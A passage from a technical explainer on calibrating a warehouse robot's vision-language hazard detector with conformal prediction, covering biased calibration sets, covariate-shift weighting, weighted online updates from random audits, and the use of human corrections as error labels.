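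A simpler option is to pick one frame at random for each hazard and proceed as usual. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) proposed this for data such as repeated measurements of the same patients, and recommended repeating the draw many times and combining the results. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with an 80% target and ten calibration groups of two, average coverage was 81.8% with a single draw, 85.5% with the weighting method, and 76.6% with the groups weighted equally without the infinite score. With 50 groups of five, all three were within 1.5 percentage points of the target. The single draw's coverage varied more between calibration sets because the method discards most of the data.

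The operator still has to decide what counts as one group. A technician who spends the afternoon on the same ladder is one hazard, even if the robot passes eight times. If the robot passes each hazard four times on average, a day's 100 encounters cover 25 independent hazards, and collecting 100 independent hazards takes four days. Weighting groups equally gives a miss rate per hazard, whereas the operator's target of five misses a day counts misses on every pass. If the hazards that stay longest are also the hardest to see, the daily miss rate will be higher than the calibrated rate.

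The best frame for calibration is the last one in which braking or steering could still have kept the required distance. Later frames show the technician at closer range and score lower, so including them would make the threshold too low.

### Errors that more cases do not fix

A larger calibration set reduces chance variation, but it doesn't correct for systematic differences between the set and the robot's daily work. Staging hazards can introduce such differences. An operator can record 100 examples in a day by having a colleague climb a ladder in the middle of a well-lit aisle while the robot drives past, but natural hazards are often half hidden behind a rack.

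A rough model gives the size of the error. Suppose the robot only ever misses half-hidden hazards. They make up a share h of natural hazards, but a share h′ of the calibration set. In a large set, 5% of the hazards lie above the threshold, all of them half hidden, so the robot misses a share alpha/h′ of that kind. Its miss rate at work is then

alpha × h/h′.

If 30% of natural hazards are half hidden but only 10% of staged ones are, the robot misses 15% of real hazards instead of 5%. If none of the staged hazards are half hidden, the miss rate could reach 30%. Engineers who stage too many difficult cases can instead make the robot overcautious.

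To avoid this, the operator can copy the positions of hazards from recordings of normal work, or stage hazards at places and times drawn at random from the robot's routes. Logging staged and natural hazards separately also helps the operator compare their scores. If the natural hazards tend to score higher, the staged set is too easy.

Commissioning on quiet shifts has the same effect. Managers like to keep a new robot away from busy staff, so it collects its cases when there are few people or pallets in the aisles and little to hide a technician. The formula above applies again, with h measured on a normal day. Quiet night shifts may also be darker, which raises the scores and partly offsets the error, but the two biases can't be relied on to cancel. Sampling hours from all shifts, in proportion to how much the robot will work in each, removes the need to estimate these biases.

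Some hazards may be too rare to appear in the calibration set. Suppose chemical spills make up one in 1,000 hazards. One occurs in the warehouse every ten days, and a set of 100 hazards has a 90% chance of containing none. Missing every spill would hardly change the robot's overall miss rate, so the 5% target gives no protection against them. Giving spills their own threshold doesn't help without examples, because the threshold would be infinite and the robot would treat every patch of floor as a possible spill. The operator can stage at least 19 different spills or manage the danger another way, such as with a rule that staff stop the robot when they report a spill.

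Labellers also disagree about what counts as a hazard. One counts a ladder as in use when a technician is standing beside it with a toolbox, while another waits until he has a foot on a rung. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* used collisions in a simulator as its labels and notes that reliable labels would be harder to get for semantic violations such as failing to yield.

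The threshold depends on how the operator settles disagreements between labellers. Suppose both labellers agree on 100 hazards, which put the threshold at 0.80, and disagree on another ten cases, all with scores above 0.80. If the operator leaves out the disputed cases and they are real hazards, the robot misses 14 of 110 hazards (12.7%), the ten disputed ones and four of the agreed ones. Counting all ten as hazards raises the threshold, and if they are not hazards, the robot will stop for harmless objects such as toolboxes.

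A written rule, such as "in use means that anyone is touching the ladder", settles many of these cases before labelling starts. A third person can decide the rest. The operator should compute the threshold with and without the disputed cases. If the two thresholds are close, the disagreement doesn't matter much, but if they are far apart, the site's definition of a hazard needs revising. Wrong labels also distort coverage, even when both labellers agree on them.

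Finally, the calibration set goes out of date as the site changes, for example when staff move racks, a supplier changes the colour of its ladders or dust builds up on the camera. The miss rate can drift in either direction, depending on whether the changes raise or lower the scores of real hazards. The operator can use the written record of conditions to decide when to collect a new set, for example after new lighting or a new camera is installed.

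A small monthly refresh is also useful, mainly for replacing old cases, but it is a weak way to detect a rising miss rate. With 20 new hazards a month and a true miss rate of 5%, four or more misses would occur in only 1.6% of months, so that count would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation. But if the miss rate had doubled to 10%, four or more misses would still occur in only 13% of months.

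### Borrowing cases from other warehouses

A company that runs several warehouses may have hundreds of labelled hazards before it opens a new one. Pooling them without adjustment assumes that the new site has the same mix of hazards as the old ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to old cases that resemble the new site's. The weight w(x) is the likelihood ratio, meaning how common an input x is at the new site divided by how common it is in the calibration data. For a new case x, old case i gets the share

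w(x_i) / (sum of all old weights + w(x)),

and the new case's own share goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the score at which the shares add up to 95%.

Suppose the old sites supply 200 hazards, of which 10% are half hidden, compared with 30% at the new site. Each half-hidden hazard gets a weight of 3 and each clearly visible one a weight of 0.78. This corrects the threefold error in the earlier example, but unequal weights make the data less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

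(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which is about 138 here. If only one of the 200 old hazards had been half hidden, its weight would be 60 and the effective size would be 11. A new half-hidden hazard would also put 23% of the total weight on the infinite score, so the robot would keep every constraint active in such scenes. That is inconvenient but safe.

The operator can estimate the weights without labels from the new site by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If the classifier gives an image a probability p of being new, the image's weight is p/(1 − p). In the warehouse, if the method's assumptions hold, the weights for all images differ from the weights for hazards alone only by a constant factor, which cancels in the formula. The operator can therefore apply weights estimated from unlabelled images to the old hazards.

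Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% coverage target and an artificial shift between calibration and test data. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated with either of two kinds of classifier gave 91.0%. But each measurement had only five features, and the shift had exactly the form that one of the classifiers assumes. The other classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 1 that a case came from the test data, which would have made that case's weight infinite, so the researchers capped the classifier's probabilities at 0.99.

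Such certainty would be common with camera images. A classifier can recognise the new warehouse by its floor colour, and then no old image counts as similar to a new one. It is safer to compare sites on a few features that affect how hard hazards are to see, such as brightness, distance and how much of the object is hidden. This works if those features account for all the differences that matter.

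*KMM-CP* (2026), a newer method of the same family, states two conditions for the weighting to work. First, every kind of input at the new site must also occur in the calibration data, so weighting can't help when the robot enters a cold store for the first time and frost forms on its lens. Second, the same input must be equally likely to involve a hazard at both sites. If staff at the old warehouse put ladders away after use but staff at the new one leave them standing in the aisles, a half-hidden ladder at the new site is much less likely to have somebody on it, and the weighted data no longer reflect the actual hazard.

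Even with correct weights, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) bounds how far coverage can deviate with a single set. The bound depends on how unequal the weights are overall and on their average over the share alpha of the new site's cases where they are highest, so the largest possible weight is not decisive. A few extreme images therefore loosen the bound less than a 5% slice of the new site's work that was very rare at the old sites.

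### Mixtures of familiar places

If the old data come from clearly different environments, the operator can estimate which of them a new image resembles. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier that gives each new image a probability of belonging to each known environment. The threshold is the lowest score at which the average of the environments' coverage rates, weighted by these probabilities, reaches the target. An image that is 70% likely to be from a cold store and 30% likely from an outdoor yard gets a threshold based mostly on cold-store hazards.

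They tested this on ImageNet photographs divided into 26 groups of object types, with 100 random mixtures of the groups as test environments and a 95% target. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short in some mixtures, while their method reached the target in all of them. Applying the hardest group's threshold to every image was also safe but far too cautious. Another version, which has no group information and uses only the 10% of calibration cases most similar to the new image, reached the target in most mixtures but has no guarantee. The groups differed in the objects they showed, and a classifier can probably recognise that more easily than a difference in clutter or working habits.

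The guarantee requires the new site to be a mixture of known environments, and the classifier's probabilities to be right on average for each group of images that receives the same probabilities. A simpler version averages the probabilities over the whole site, so they need to be right only for the site as a whole. If the environments are zones of the warehouse, that average would be misleading, because the loading bays and aisle crossings account for 5% of judgements but 90% of hazards, and the threshold has to be based on the mix of zones among hazards. A completely new environment is more dangerous, because the classifier's probabilities always add up to 100% across the known environments. It will classify a greenhouse as some mixture of cold store and yard, and the robot will get a threshold that looks normal but isn't covered by the guarantee.

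### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the new site differs from the old ones. They split a small labelled set from the new site into two parts. One part trains a second model to predict whether the existing model's top answer is right. They call this an audit model, though it is unrelated to people reviewing recordings. The other part sets the threshold.

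For a choice between two labels, the second model's estimate of how often the VLM is right replaces the VLM's original probability. Suppose the VLM labels a half-hidden ladder "stored" with a probability of 0.70, but the second model estimates that the VLM is right only 40% of the time in such views. "Stored" now gets 0.40 and "in use" gets 0.60, so the nonconformity score of "in use" falls from 0.70 to 0.40. The robot becomes more likely to keep its distance here without doing so everywhere else. Another version keeps the VLM's scores but adjusts the threshold according to the second model's estimate of the VLM's reliability.

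One test used a tumour classifier trained on images from one hospital. In the target data, 90% of the images came from that hospital and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled images, all the methods achieved the required 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of it on images where the classifier was unreliable. The new method covered more of those images with prediction sets about as small, whereas retraining the classifier produced unnecessarily large sets.

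The overall coverage guarantee holds even if the second model is poor, because the data used to set the threshold is not used to train that model. A poor second model does lose the benefit for difficult cases, though, and Zhou and colleagues name very small datasets as the main weakness. This weakness matters in a warehouse, where a random sample of 200 judgements contains about two hazards. Trained on that sample, the second model would learn to rate even a VLM that never reports hazards as reliable. Training needs a sample with many more hazards, and the threshold must again be set using only real hazards. Splitting 100 hazards evenly leaves 50 for the threshold, while splitting fewer than 38 leaves too few to set a finite threshold. The guarantee applies only to the site that supplied the labels.

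### Thresholds that depend on the scene

Split Label-Localized Conformal Prediction (SLLCP), the method in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, sets a different threshold for each driving scene. It starts with the VLM's internal representation of an image that has the planned path drawn on it. A simple classifier uses this representation to estimate the probability that the path is unsafe, and a projection places the image on a two-dimensional map where similar scenes should lie close together. For each label, SLLCP then computes a quantile of past scores, giving more weight to scenes that are nearby on the map.

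This local threshold has no guarantee, so the method corrects it using a separate set of labelled scenes. It measures how far each scene's score lies above or below its local threshold, then adds the conformal quantile of these differences to the threshold. Unsafe scenes get their own correction. If scenes with the same label are exchangeable, this keeps the miss rate for unsafe paths within the target however bad the map is, though only on average over all types of scene.

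The experiment used 40,455 frames from 30 simulated traffic scenarios involving hard braking, walls and pedestrians on the road. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds led to a collision. None of the test scenarios appeared in the calibration data. The target was 90% coverage of unsafe paths.

| Method | Unsafe paths flagged (Qwen / Cosmos VLM) | False alarms on safe paths (Qwen / Cosmos VLM) |
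|---|---|---|
| VLM's own answer | 4.6% / 39.1% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| SLLCP with one threshold for all scenes | 77.5% / 80.5% | 27.7% / 30.4% |
| SLLCP with one correction for both labels | 70.9% / 66.7% | 15.4% / 11.9% |
| Full SLLCP | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% |

Both the local weighting and the separate correction for unsafe scenes clearly help. The full method's two results are just below 90%, within the paper's calculated range for chance variation. But that calculation treats frames as independent, and these come from 30 scenarios, with about 1,350 frames per scenario. The 856 unsafe frames used for the correction also show the same few pallets many times, and the paper acknowledges that correlated frames break exchangeability.

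The method would have further difficulties at a new warehouse. It needs access to the VLM's internal representation, which rules out models available only through a provider's interface. Its results are sensitive to how the map is built. The weights always add up to one, so a scene unlike anything in the calibration data still gets a local threshold from its nearest neighbours, however far away they are. The method also has to split the labelled hazards between two tasks, and the experiment had about 3,500 unsafe frames for both.

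False alarms may be the bigger obstacle. At the rates in this experiment, the warehouse robot would activate 4,400 to 5,100 spurious constraints a day.

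## Random audits and updates weighted by the chance of a label

A site calibration set goes out of date, and complaints leave out the misses that nobody noticed. Random audits supply current labels without relying on anyone to notice a miss. The robot records its normal work, and a person reviews a random sample of the recorded cases.

With a random audit, the operator also knows each case's chance of review. If the operator draws 200 of the day's 10,000 judgements at random, each has a 2% chance of being reviewed, whether the robot was right or wrong. With complaints, the operator has to guess how likely a case is to be reported.

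### Dividing the step by the probability

Zhao and colleagues call their version of the online conformal update Intermittent Quantile Tracking (IQT). Let p(t) be the propensity of case t, and let obs(t) equal 1 if its label arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Then

q(t+1) = q(t) + (gamma/p(t)) × (err(t) − alpha) × obs(t).

A case without a label leaves the threshold alone, and a case with one moves it 1/p(t) times as far as under full feedback. The threshold and the true label have already determined err(t) before the draw, so only the draw is left to chance. The expected step is therefore

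p(t) × (gamma/p(t)) × (err(t) − alpha) + (1 − p(t)) × 0 = gamma × (err(t) − alpha),

which is the step under full feedback. A reviewed case with a 2% propensity stands in for 50 cases. Survey statisticians use the same weighting, known as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, as *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) points out.

In the warehouse, the update takes a step only if the reviewer finds a real hazard. The operator doesn't need to know how many hazards the robot met that day, because the weights make up for those that nobody reviewed.

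The step size has to change, however. With gamma = 0.05 and p = 0.02, one audited miss raises the threshold by 2.375, although scores only run from 0 to 1. If the threshold started at 0.80, it would then take 18 audited catches to bring it back down to 1. Uniform audits find about two hazards a day, so every constraint would stay active for nine days. Setting gamma to 0.001 restores the step sizes used earlier but slows the reaction. If the miss rate rose to 25%, the threshold would climb by 0.02 a day on average and take at least ten days to get from 0.60 to 0.80.

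### Tests with one label in ten

Zhao and colleagues tested IQT on Amazon and Google share prices and on electricity data, with a 90% coverage target and four forecasting models. In the hardest setting, each true value had a 10% chance of being revealed. They compared the weighted update with an unweighted one at three learning rates, which set the step size as a multiple of the largest recent score. These are the Amazon results for the simplest forecasting model, averaged over five runs:

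| Learning rate | Unweighted: coverage | Unweighted: average interval width | Weighted: coverage | Weighted: average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3% | 47.5 | 93.7% | 425.4 |
| 0.1 | 87.6% | 16.9 | 90.3% | 47.5 |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 9.4 | 87.6% | 16.9 |

Weighting increased coverage at every learning rate, but at the highest one it made the intervals nine times as wide. Because p was the same for every case, dividing by it just multiplied the learning rate by ten, so the weighted results at 0.1 and 0.01 match the unweighted results at 1 and 0.1. The experiment therefore shows how much the step size matters, but can't show whether weighting corrects for uneven labelling.

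Steps that are too small can be just as harmful. When a transformer model predicted Google's share price, the unweighted update at the lowest learning rate covered 23.4% of the true values, and its longest run of errors averaged 873 cases. The weighted update, whose steps were ten times as large, covered 79.3%. An operator should therefore choose gamma/p, the distance that one label moves the threshold, rather than gamma alone.

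### Using a prior guess about the scores

*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) adds a prior guess about where the scores of true labels lie. In the warehouse, this guess could come from the site calibration set.

The method applies the weighted step to a transformed threshold and then converts the result back. The transformed value of a threshold q is F(q) + sigma × q, where F(q) is the share of scores that the prior places below q and sigma is a positive constant. This value changes faster with q where the prior places many scores, so a given step moves the threshold less there than where the prior places few. The smaller move is appropriate because even a small change in the threshold there affects many cases.

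They tested the method on locating a device in one of three buildings from the strength of the radio signals it received. The chance of a label was 50% in the first building, 30% in the second and 10% in the third. The model had the least training data for the first building, so labels were most common where they expected it to be least accurate. Over 2,400 cases, the method's miscoverage rate approached the 10% target. The rate for a Bayesian method with no coverage guarantee ended above the target. The new method's thresholds also had a lower quantile loss, a standard penalty for setting a threshold too high or too low, than those of the plain weighted update.

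The chance of a label differed between buildings, so this experiment needed the weights, unlike the share-price tests. But every method Wang and colleagues compared used weights, so the results don't show how much worse an unweighted update would have done.

### A guarantee about the average run

With a constant step size and propensity, the proposition that Zhao and colleagues published for IQT says that the error rate differs from alpha by at most

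(B + gamma/p)/(gamma × T).

The bound as printed contains no expectation, so it would apply to every run, whichever labels arrive, and that can't be right. With p = 10%, gamma = 0.05, B = 1 and alpha = 5%, the bound is 75 percentage points after 40 cases. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.50 and every true label scores 0.90. There is a 1.5% chance that none of the 40 cases gets a label. The threshold then stays at 0.50 and all 40 cases are errors, so the gap is 95 points. No update rule can prevent this, because there are no labels to update on.

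Longer runs break the printed bound even without such bad luck. The luck of the draw makes the error rate vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about

√(alpha × (1 − alpha) × (1 − p)/(p × T)).

After 10,000 cases this is 0.65 points, while the printed bound is 0.3 points, so most runs would exceed it.

The mistake is in Zhao and colleagues' proof in Appendix C. They average over which labels arrive while holding all the errors fixed, as if a label had no effect on later errors. In the example, the first case is an error. If it gets a label, the threshold jumps to 0.975 and the second case is covered. Otherwise, the second case is an error too. Once we know the outcome of the second case, the chance that the first case had a label is therefore 0% or 100%, not 10%.

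Taking the cases in order and averaging over each draw, given only what came before it, repairs the argument. The propensity then cancels as in the derivation above, and the telescoping argument bounds the gap between alpha and the expected error rate. Wang and colleagues' theorem also takes an expectation over which labels arrive, although their introduction describes the coverage as "deterministic". *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) likewise restates the IQT result with an expectation. Zhao and colleagues' long-run claim still holds. If the step size is constant and the propensity stays above some fixed minimum, the error rate of a single run approaches alpha with probability one, though more slowly than the printed bound implies.

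So the guarantee holds on average over hypothetical repeats of the same months with different random audits. It is also weak at the warehouse's scale. With gamma = 0.001 and p = 0.02, the bound on the expected gap is still 10.5 percentage points after 10,000 hazards, or 100 days.

For a single run, the operator needs a bound that holds with high probability. In *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove one for a similar weighted update, provided the chance of a label is always known and above a fixed minimum, p_min. When the number of cases, T, is large, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(p_min × T), so halving it takes four times as many cases. They also prove that no method in a broad class can improve on this rate. High-probability bounds are noticeably looser than bounds on the average across runs. For the method of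 Skalse and colleagues, with 32 candidate thresholds and a million rounds, the bound on the coverage shortfall is 13.1 points if it must hold in 95% of runs, compared with 4.7 for the average.

Qiao and colleagues also describe a way to make the updates less noisy. A model estimates the chance of an error in every case, and the weighted labels correct the estimate's mistakes. A good estimate can reduce the noise, and even a poor one doesn't bias the result if the chance of each case being labelled is known. However, both of their updates take a step for every case, labelled or not, so if a robot counts only real hazards as cases, somebody would have to count all of those hazards.

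### Spending 200 reviews a day

Suppose the operator can pay for 200 reviews a day. Uniform sampling would choose 2% of all judgements and find about two real hazards a day, each with a weight of 50.

Alternatively, the operator can split the budget by location, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Giving 100 reviews to the loading bays and aisle crossings covers 20% of the 500 judgements there and finds about 18 hazards a day. The other 100 cover 1.05% of the remaining 9,500 judgements and find one hazard every nine or ten days. An audited hazard has a weight of 5 at the bays and crossings and 95 elsewhere.

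The weights are essential under this plan. Suppose that at the current threshold the robot misses 3% of hazards at the bays and crossings and half of those elsewhere. Its overall miss rate is 7.7%, but the miss rate among audited hazards is only 3.3%, because nearly all of them are at the bays and crossings. An unweighted update would lower the threshold as if the robot were too cautious. Qiao and colleagues measured a similar failure in a decision system that observes only the outcomes of the actions it takes. When the minimum chance of choosing an action was 0.1%, unweighted Adaptive Conformal Inference with a 90% target covered only about 42% of the possible outcomes of the worst-covered action.

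Splitting the budget makes the estimated number of misses more precise if the misses are where the operator expects them. Counting each audited miss by its weight gives an unbiased estimate under either plan. If the robot misses 5% of hazards in every part of the warehouse, the estimate from 50 days of uniform sampling has a standard error of 2.2 misses a day, and the split plan reduces this to 1.1. But if all five daily misses happen outside the bays and crossings, the split plan has a standard error of 3.1, which is worse than uniform sampling. A single audited miss there would also raise the threshold by 0.09, even with gamma = 0.001.

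If the miss rate were 5% everywhere, assigning about 80 reviews to the bays and crossings and 120 to the rest would give the smallest standard error, but only slightly smaller than an even split would. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) similarly samples uniformly within each slice of the data when the user wants a guarantee for every slice.

The chance of review can also vary by image. For example, the operator could review more of the cases whose hazard score is close to the threshold. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) allows this as long as the probability never falls below a fixed minimum. In the warehouse, that minimum protects against the VLM's confident mistakes. If the VLM is almost certain that an occupied ladder is stored, the hazard score is far from the threshold, so only the minimum gives a reviewer a chance of finding the mistake.

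### Fifty-nine hazards without a miss

Audits can also test whether a fixed threshold meets the 5% target. If the miss rate were 5%, the chance that n randomly chosen hazards included no miss would be 0.95^n, which is 5.1% for 58 hazards and 4.8% for 59. An operator who audits 59 randomly chosen hazards and finds no miss can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate was at most 5%. Audited judgements without a hazard don't count towards the 59.

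A robot with a true miss rate of 2% passes this test only 30% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% passes 55% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the required number of hazards to 93. The operator has to choose the rule before starting, because extending an audit after a miss makes the 95% figure wrong. Checking the results every day requires the sequential methods described later.

Uniform sampling finds two hazards a day, so it takes 30 days to reach 59. The split plan reaches 59 in four days, but nearly all of its hazards come from the bays and crossings, so the claim is valid only for those zones. A robot that caught every hazard there but missed five of the ten daily hazards elsewhere would probably pass. The operator would have to run the split plan for 57 days to be 95% sure of detecting such a robot.

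| Claim: miss rate of at most 5% | Uniform sampling | Split plan |
|---|---|---|
| Loading bays and aisle crossings | 33 days | 4 days |
| All other aisles | 295 days | about 560 days |
| Whole warehouse | 30 days | 57 days |

These durations are averages and assume that the reviewers find no misses. Proving the target separately for the quiet aisles takes so long that, as with calibration, it may be better to leave the constraints on there.

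An audit claim relies on fewer assumptions than a calibration guarantee. The randomness comes from the operator's random draw, so hazards don't have to be independent or exchangeable. However, the claim covers only the days in the log and can be extended to next month only if conditions stay the same.

### Hazards that an audit cannot find

The weighting can't correct for cases that have no chance of review. Qiao and colleagues assume there are no such cases, and *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), which uses similar weights when an observation may be cut off early, also requires every probability to be positive. In the warehouse, the recorder may be off during battery changes, or the site's privacy rules may forbid recording near the break room. If 10% of hazards have no chance of review and the audited miss rate for the rest is 5%, the overall miss rate could be as high as 14.5%, since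 the robot might miss every hazard that can't be reviewed.

The log can also omit hazards. If the robot never detects a ladder, it makes no judgement about it, so a sample of logged judgements can't include it. To catch such hazards, the operator can instead sample short video clips and ask reviewers to list every hazard they see. A hazard that stays in view for a long time would appear in several clips, which raises its chance of review. To give each hazard a single known probability of being counted, the operator can count it only in the clip that contains the last moment when the robot could still have kept its distance.

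To save storage, many robots record video only when something happens, such as an emergency stop or an active constraint. A miss usually triggers neither. If only active constraints trigger a recording, reviewers will see catches and spurious constraints but no misses. Every audited hazard then lowers the threshold, until the robot ignores most hazards and records very little. It is better to choose random moments in advance and save those regardless of what happens. At 20 seconds each, 200 clips a day add up to 67 minutes of video. The operator can still review every emergency stop, as long as those cases get a probability of 1 and a weight of 1.

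Reviewers can only judge what the camera recorded. If a rack hides the technician completely, a reviewer will see an empty ladder and mark the robot's decision as correct. Suppose the camera never shows three of the 100 daily hazards, and the robot misses those three and 5% of the others. The audit will show a miss rate of 5%, but the true rate is 7.9%. More reviews won't change this. Footage from later in the same pass and fixed ceiling cameras can help. The operator could also send someone to inspect the scene at a few randomly chosen moments, which doesn't depend on any camera.

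Reviewers may also give up on unclear recordings. If they mark half of the misses as "can't tell" but none of the catches, a miss is half as likely to get a label as the recorded propensity implies. The odds formula for skipped cases then gives a long-run miss rate of 9.5%. The operator can handle these recordings like disputed calibration labels.

### Reviews that arrive late

Reviewers may take a day or more to reach a clip. If every hazard eventually gets a label, Wang and Simeone's bound on the gap grows by (d + 1)/T, where d is the longest delay, counted in hazards, and T is the total number of hazards. At about 100 hazards a day, a one-day delay adds one percentage point after 10,000 hazards, and a one-week delay adds seven. The practical effect of a delay also depends on how forecast errors behave over time (*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, 2026). Labels that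 arrive a day late are still useful for a new rack layout, but not for glare that lasts an hour.

A growing backlog is more dangerous if reviewers clear it by dropping the longest or darkest clips. They should drop clips at random, and the operator should lower the propensity to account for the dropped clips. For example, if reviewers finish only 150 of 200 clips drawn uniformly at a 2% rate, the propensity is 1.5%.

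Wang and Simeone turn this idea into an algorithm for systems that can keep only a limited number of cases open. It gives each case a random time limit, closes the case if the label doesn't arrive by then, and weights the labels that do arrive by the inverse of their chance of arriving in time. The number of open cases has to grow only like the logarithm of T/d for the gap to shrink at the same rate as with unlimited capacity. For 10,000 cases and a delay of 100, that logarithm is about five before constants, whereas keeping every case open until its label arrives would require room for 101 open cases. In tests on tumour images, question answering, image classification and radio signals, the method kept the error rate close to the target. When delays are random, the bound depends on the average delay rather than the longest one, so a few very late reviews weaken it only slightly.

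This requires the delay to be unrelated to the label. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) states the condition for a monitoring method, where late labels slow the detection of a problem but don't invalidate the guarantee unless the delay depends on whether the case was a miss. Warehouse reviews could easily break this condition. A clear catch takes ten seconds to confirm, while a possible miss goes to a second reviewer and then to the safety manager. For the first week or two, the update would receive mostly catches and lower the threshold, just when the robot might need to be more careful. The operator can largely prevent this by holding each day's labels until the reviewers have finished that day's sample, then applying them together.

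## Human corrections as evidence of error

Staff also correct the robot while it works. They press its stop button, take over the controls or tell it to keep away from something. Corrections arrive within seconds, whereas an audit can take days, and the operator doesn't have to pay anyone to look for errors. But people choose when to correct the robot, so nobody knows in advance how likely they are to correct a miss, and many corrections have nothing to do with hazards.

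### What each correction establishes

The log records that somebody pressed a button, but rarely why. To find out whether the threshold was wrong, a reviewer has to check in the recording whether there was a real hazard and whether a constraint was active.

| Correction | Why people do it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot is too close to a hazard, or it is blocking a forklift | A miss, if there was a real hazard with no active constraint; otherwise usually nothing |
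| Takeover | To avoid a hazard, free a stuck robot or take a quicker route | A miss, a spurious constraint or a preference, depending on what the person steers around or through |
| Push | To protect themselves, or to clear the aisle | A miss, if the person was in danger; otherwise nothing |
| Override of a constraint | The robot has stopped for a harmless object, or the person is in a hurry | A spurious constraint, if there was no hazard; a catch, if there was |
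| Spoken instruction | To point out a hazard, or to ask for different behaviour | A miss, if it names a real hazard with no active constraint; otherwise usually a preference |

A correction that expresses a preference can easily be mistaken for evidence that the robot missed a constraint. Suppose a technician tells the robot to stay two metres from his ladder when it has correctly kept the required one metre. He wants the constraint to require a larger distance. Raising the threshold would make the robot stop for more stored ladders without giving him any more room.

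An override of a spurious constraint shouldn't change the threshold either, because the online update counts only real hazards. But the operator can still learn from the override how the robot's caution hurts its performance.

### Choosing the moment to label

People seldom react at the exact moment of the robot's mistake. The rule for choosing calibration frames also works here:

1. Find the hazard in the recording.
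2. Go to the last moment at which braking or steering could still have kept the required distance.
3. Record a miss if the constraint was inactive at that moment and a catch if it was active, whatever the person did afterwards.

Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and needs 0.75 metres to stop. To stay one metre from the ladder, it has to start braking 1.75 metres away. A bystander presses the stop button when the robot is half a metre away, about 0.8 seconds too late. By then the technician fills the image, and the score for "in use" may have dropped from 0.90 at the braking point to 0.40. With a threshold of 0.80, labelling the frame at the button press would record a catch, so the update would lower the threshold even though the robot missed the constraint when it needed to brake.

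Early reactions are harder to label. If somebody stops the robot five metres from the ladder, the robot never records a frame from 1.75 metres. The case is a catch if the constraint was already active. If it wasn't, the outcome is unknown, because the VLM might still have recognised the hazard in time. These unknown cases are more likely than average to end in a miss, so leaving them out makes the robot less cautious, while counting them all as misses makes it more cautious. The operator can compute the threshold both ways, as with disputed calibration labels.

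People can react to a robot's error before they press a button. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) cites evidence that they instinctively respond with their gaze, faces, voices and movements, although much of that evidence comes from social settings and humanoid robots. In the warehouse, a flinch would be a good reason to save the recording for review, but it wouldn't show what made the person flinch.

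### ConformalDAgger: asking for help after errors

Zhao and colleagues developed their weighted update for ConformalDAgger, a system in which a robot learns from an expert's corrections. It builds on DAgger, a standard method in which a robot imitates demonstrations, collects corrections while it works and retrains on them. In ConformalDAgger, the robot predicts its next movement and puts an interval around the prediction. An error occurs when the expert's movement falls outside the interval. Labelled errors widen the interval, and when it becomes wide enough, the robot asks the expert to take over. The expert can also intervene without being asked.

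In the main simulation, a robot moved a cup to a simulated expert's preferred location, which changed at episode 5 of 15. With ConformalDAgger, the expert intervened about 20% of the time before the change and about 60% of the time in episode 5. With the comparison method, EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree and a classifier predicts a mistake. Its intervention rate stayed at about 30%. EnsembleDAgger's error rate reached 100% at the change and later settled at 40%, while ConformalDAgger's peaked at 40% and settled at 20%. The methods performed about equally when the expert's preference didn't change.

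Zhao and colleagues also tested a real seven-joint arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. The arm learned from 50 demonstrations of straight wiping before the expert switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger requested up to about 35 time steps of help with the new pattern, and after retraining it produced a clearer zigzag than EnsembleDAgger did.

The coverage guarantee assumes that, for a given input, the chance of getting a label from a person is known and does not depend on whether the robot is wrong. The method also assumes that the expert answers every request. In the main simulations, the chance of an unrequested intervention was 20%. On the real arm, the interface prompted the user at random 20% of the time, so these interventions were more like random audits than spontaneous corrections.

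Warehouse staff intervene because something looks wrong, so they may react to misses more often than they confirm catches. Dividing every step by the same assumed probability changes only the step size, so the odds formula for skipped cases still applies and the robot ends up too cautious.

ConformalDAgger also relies on unrequested labels to detect a change. The interval's width depends on past labelled errors, not on the current image. The real arm asked for help only when the width exceeded a fixed limit, so its first evidence of the zigzag had to come from a random prompt. Zhao and colleagues warn that if the limit is too high, the robot almost never asks and has to rely on corrections people volunteer.

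### Learning from the runs that people stop

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) ask people only to stop a run when it becomes unsafe. Each stop supplies one error state, which for a drone might be its position, orientation and speed. The robot later gives a warning whenever its state is close enough to an earlier error state.

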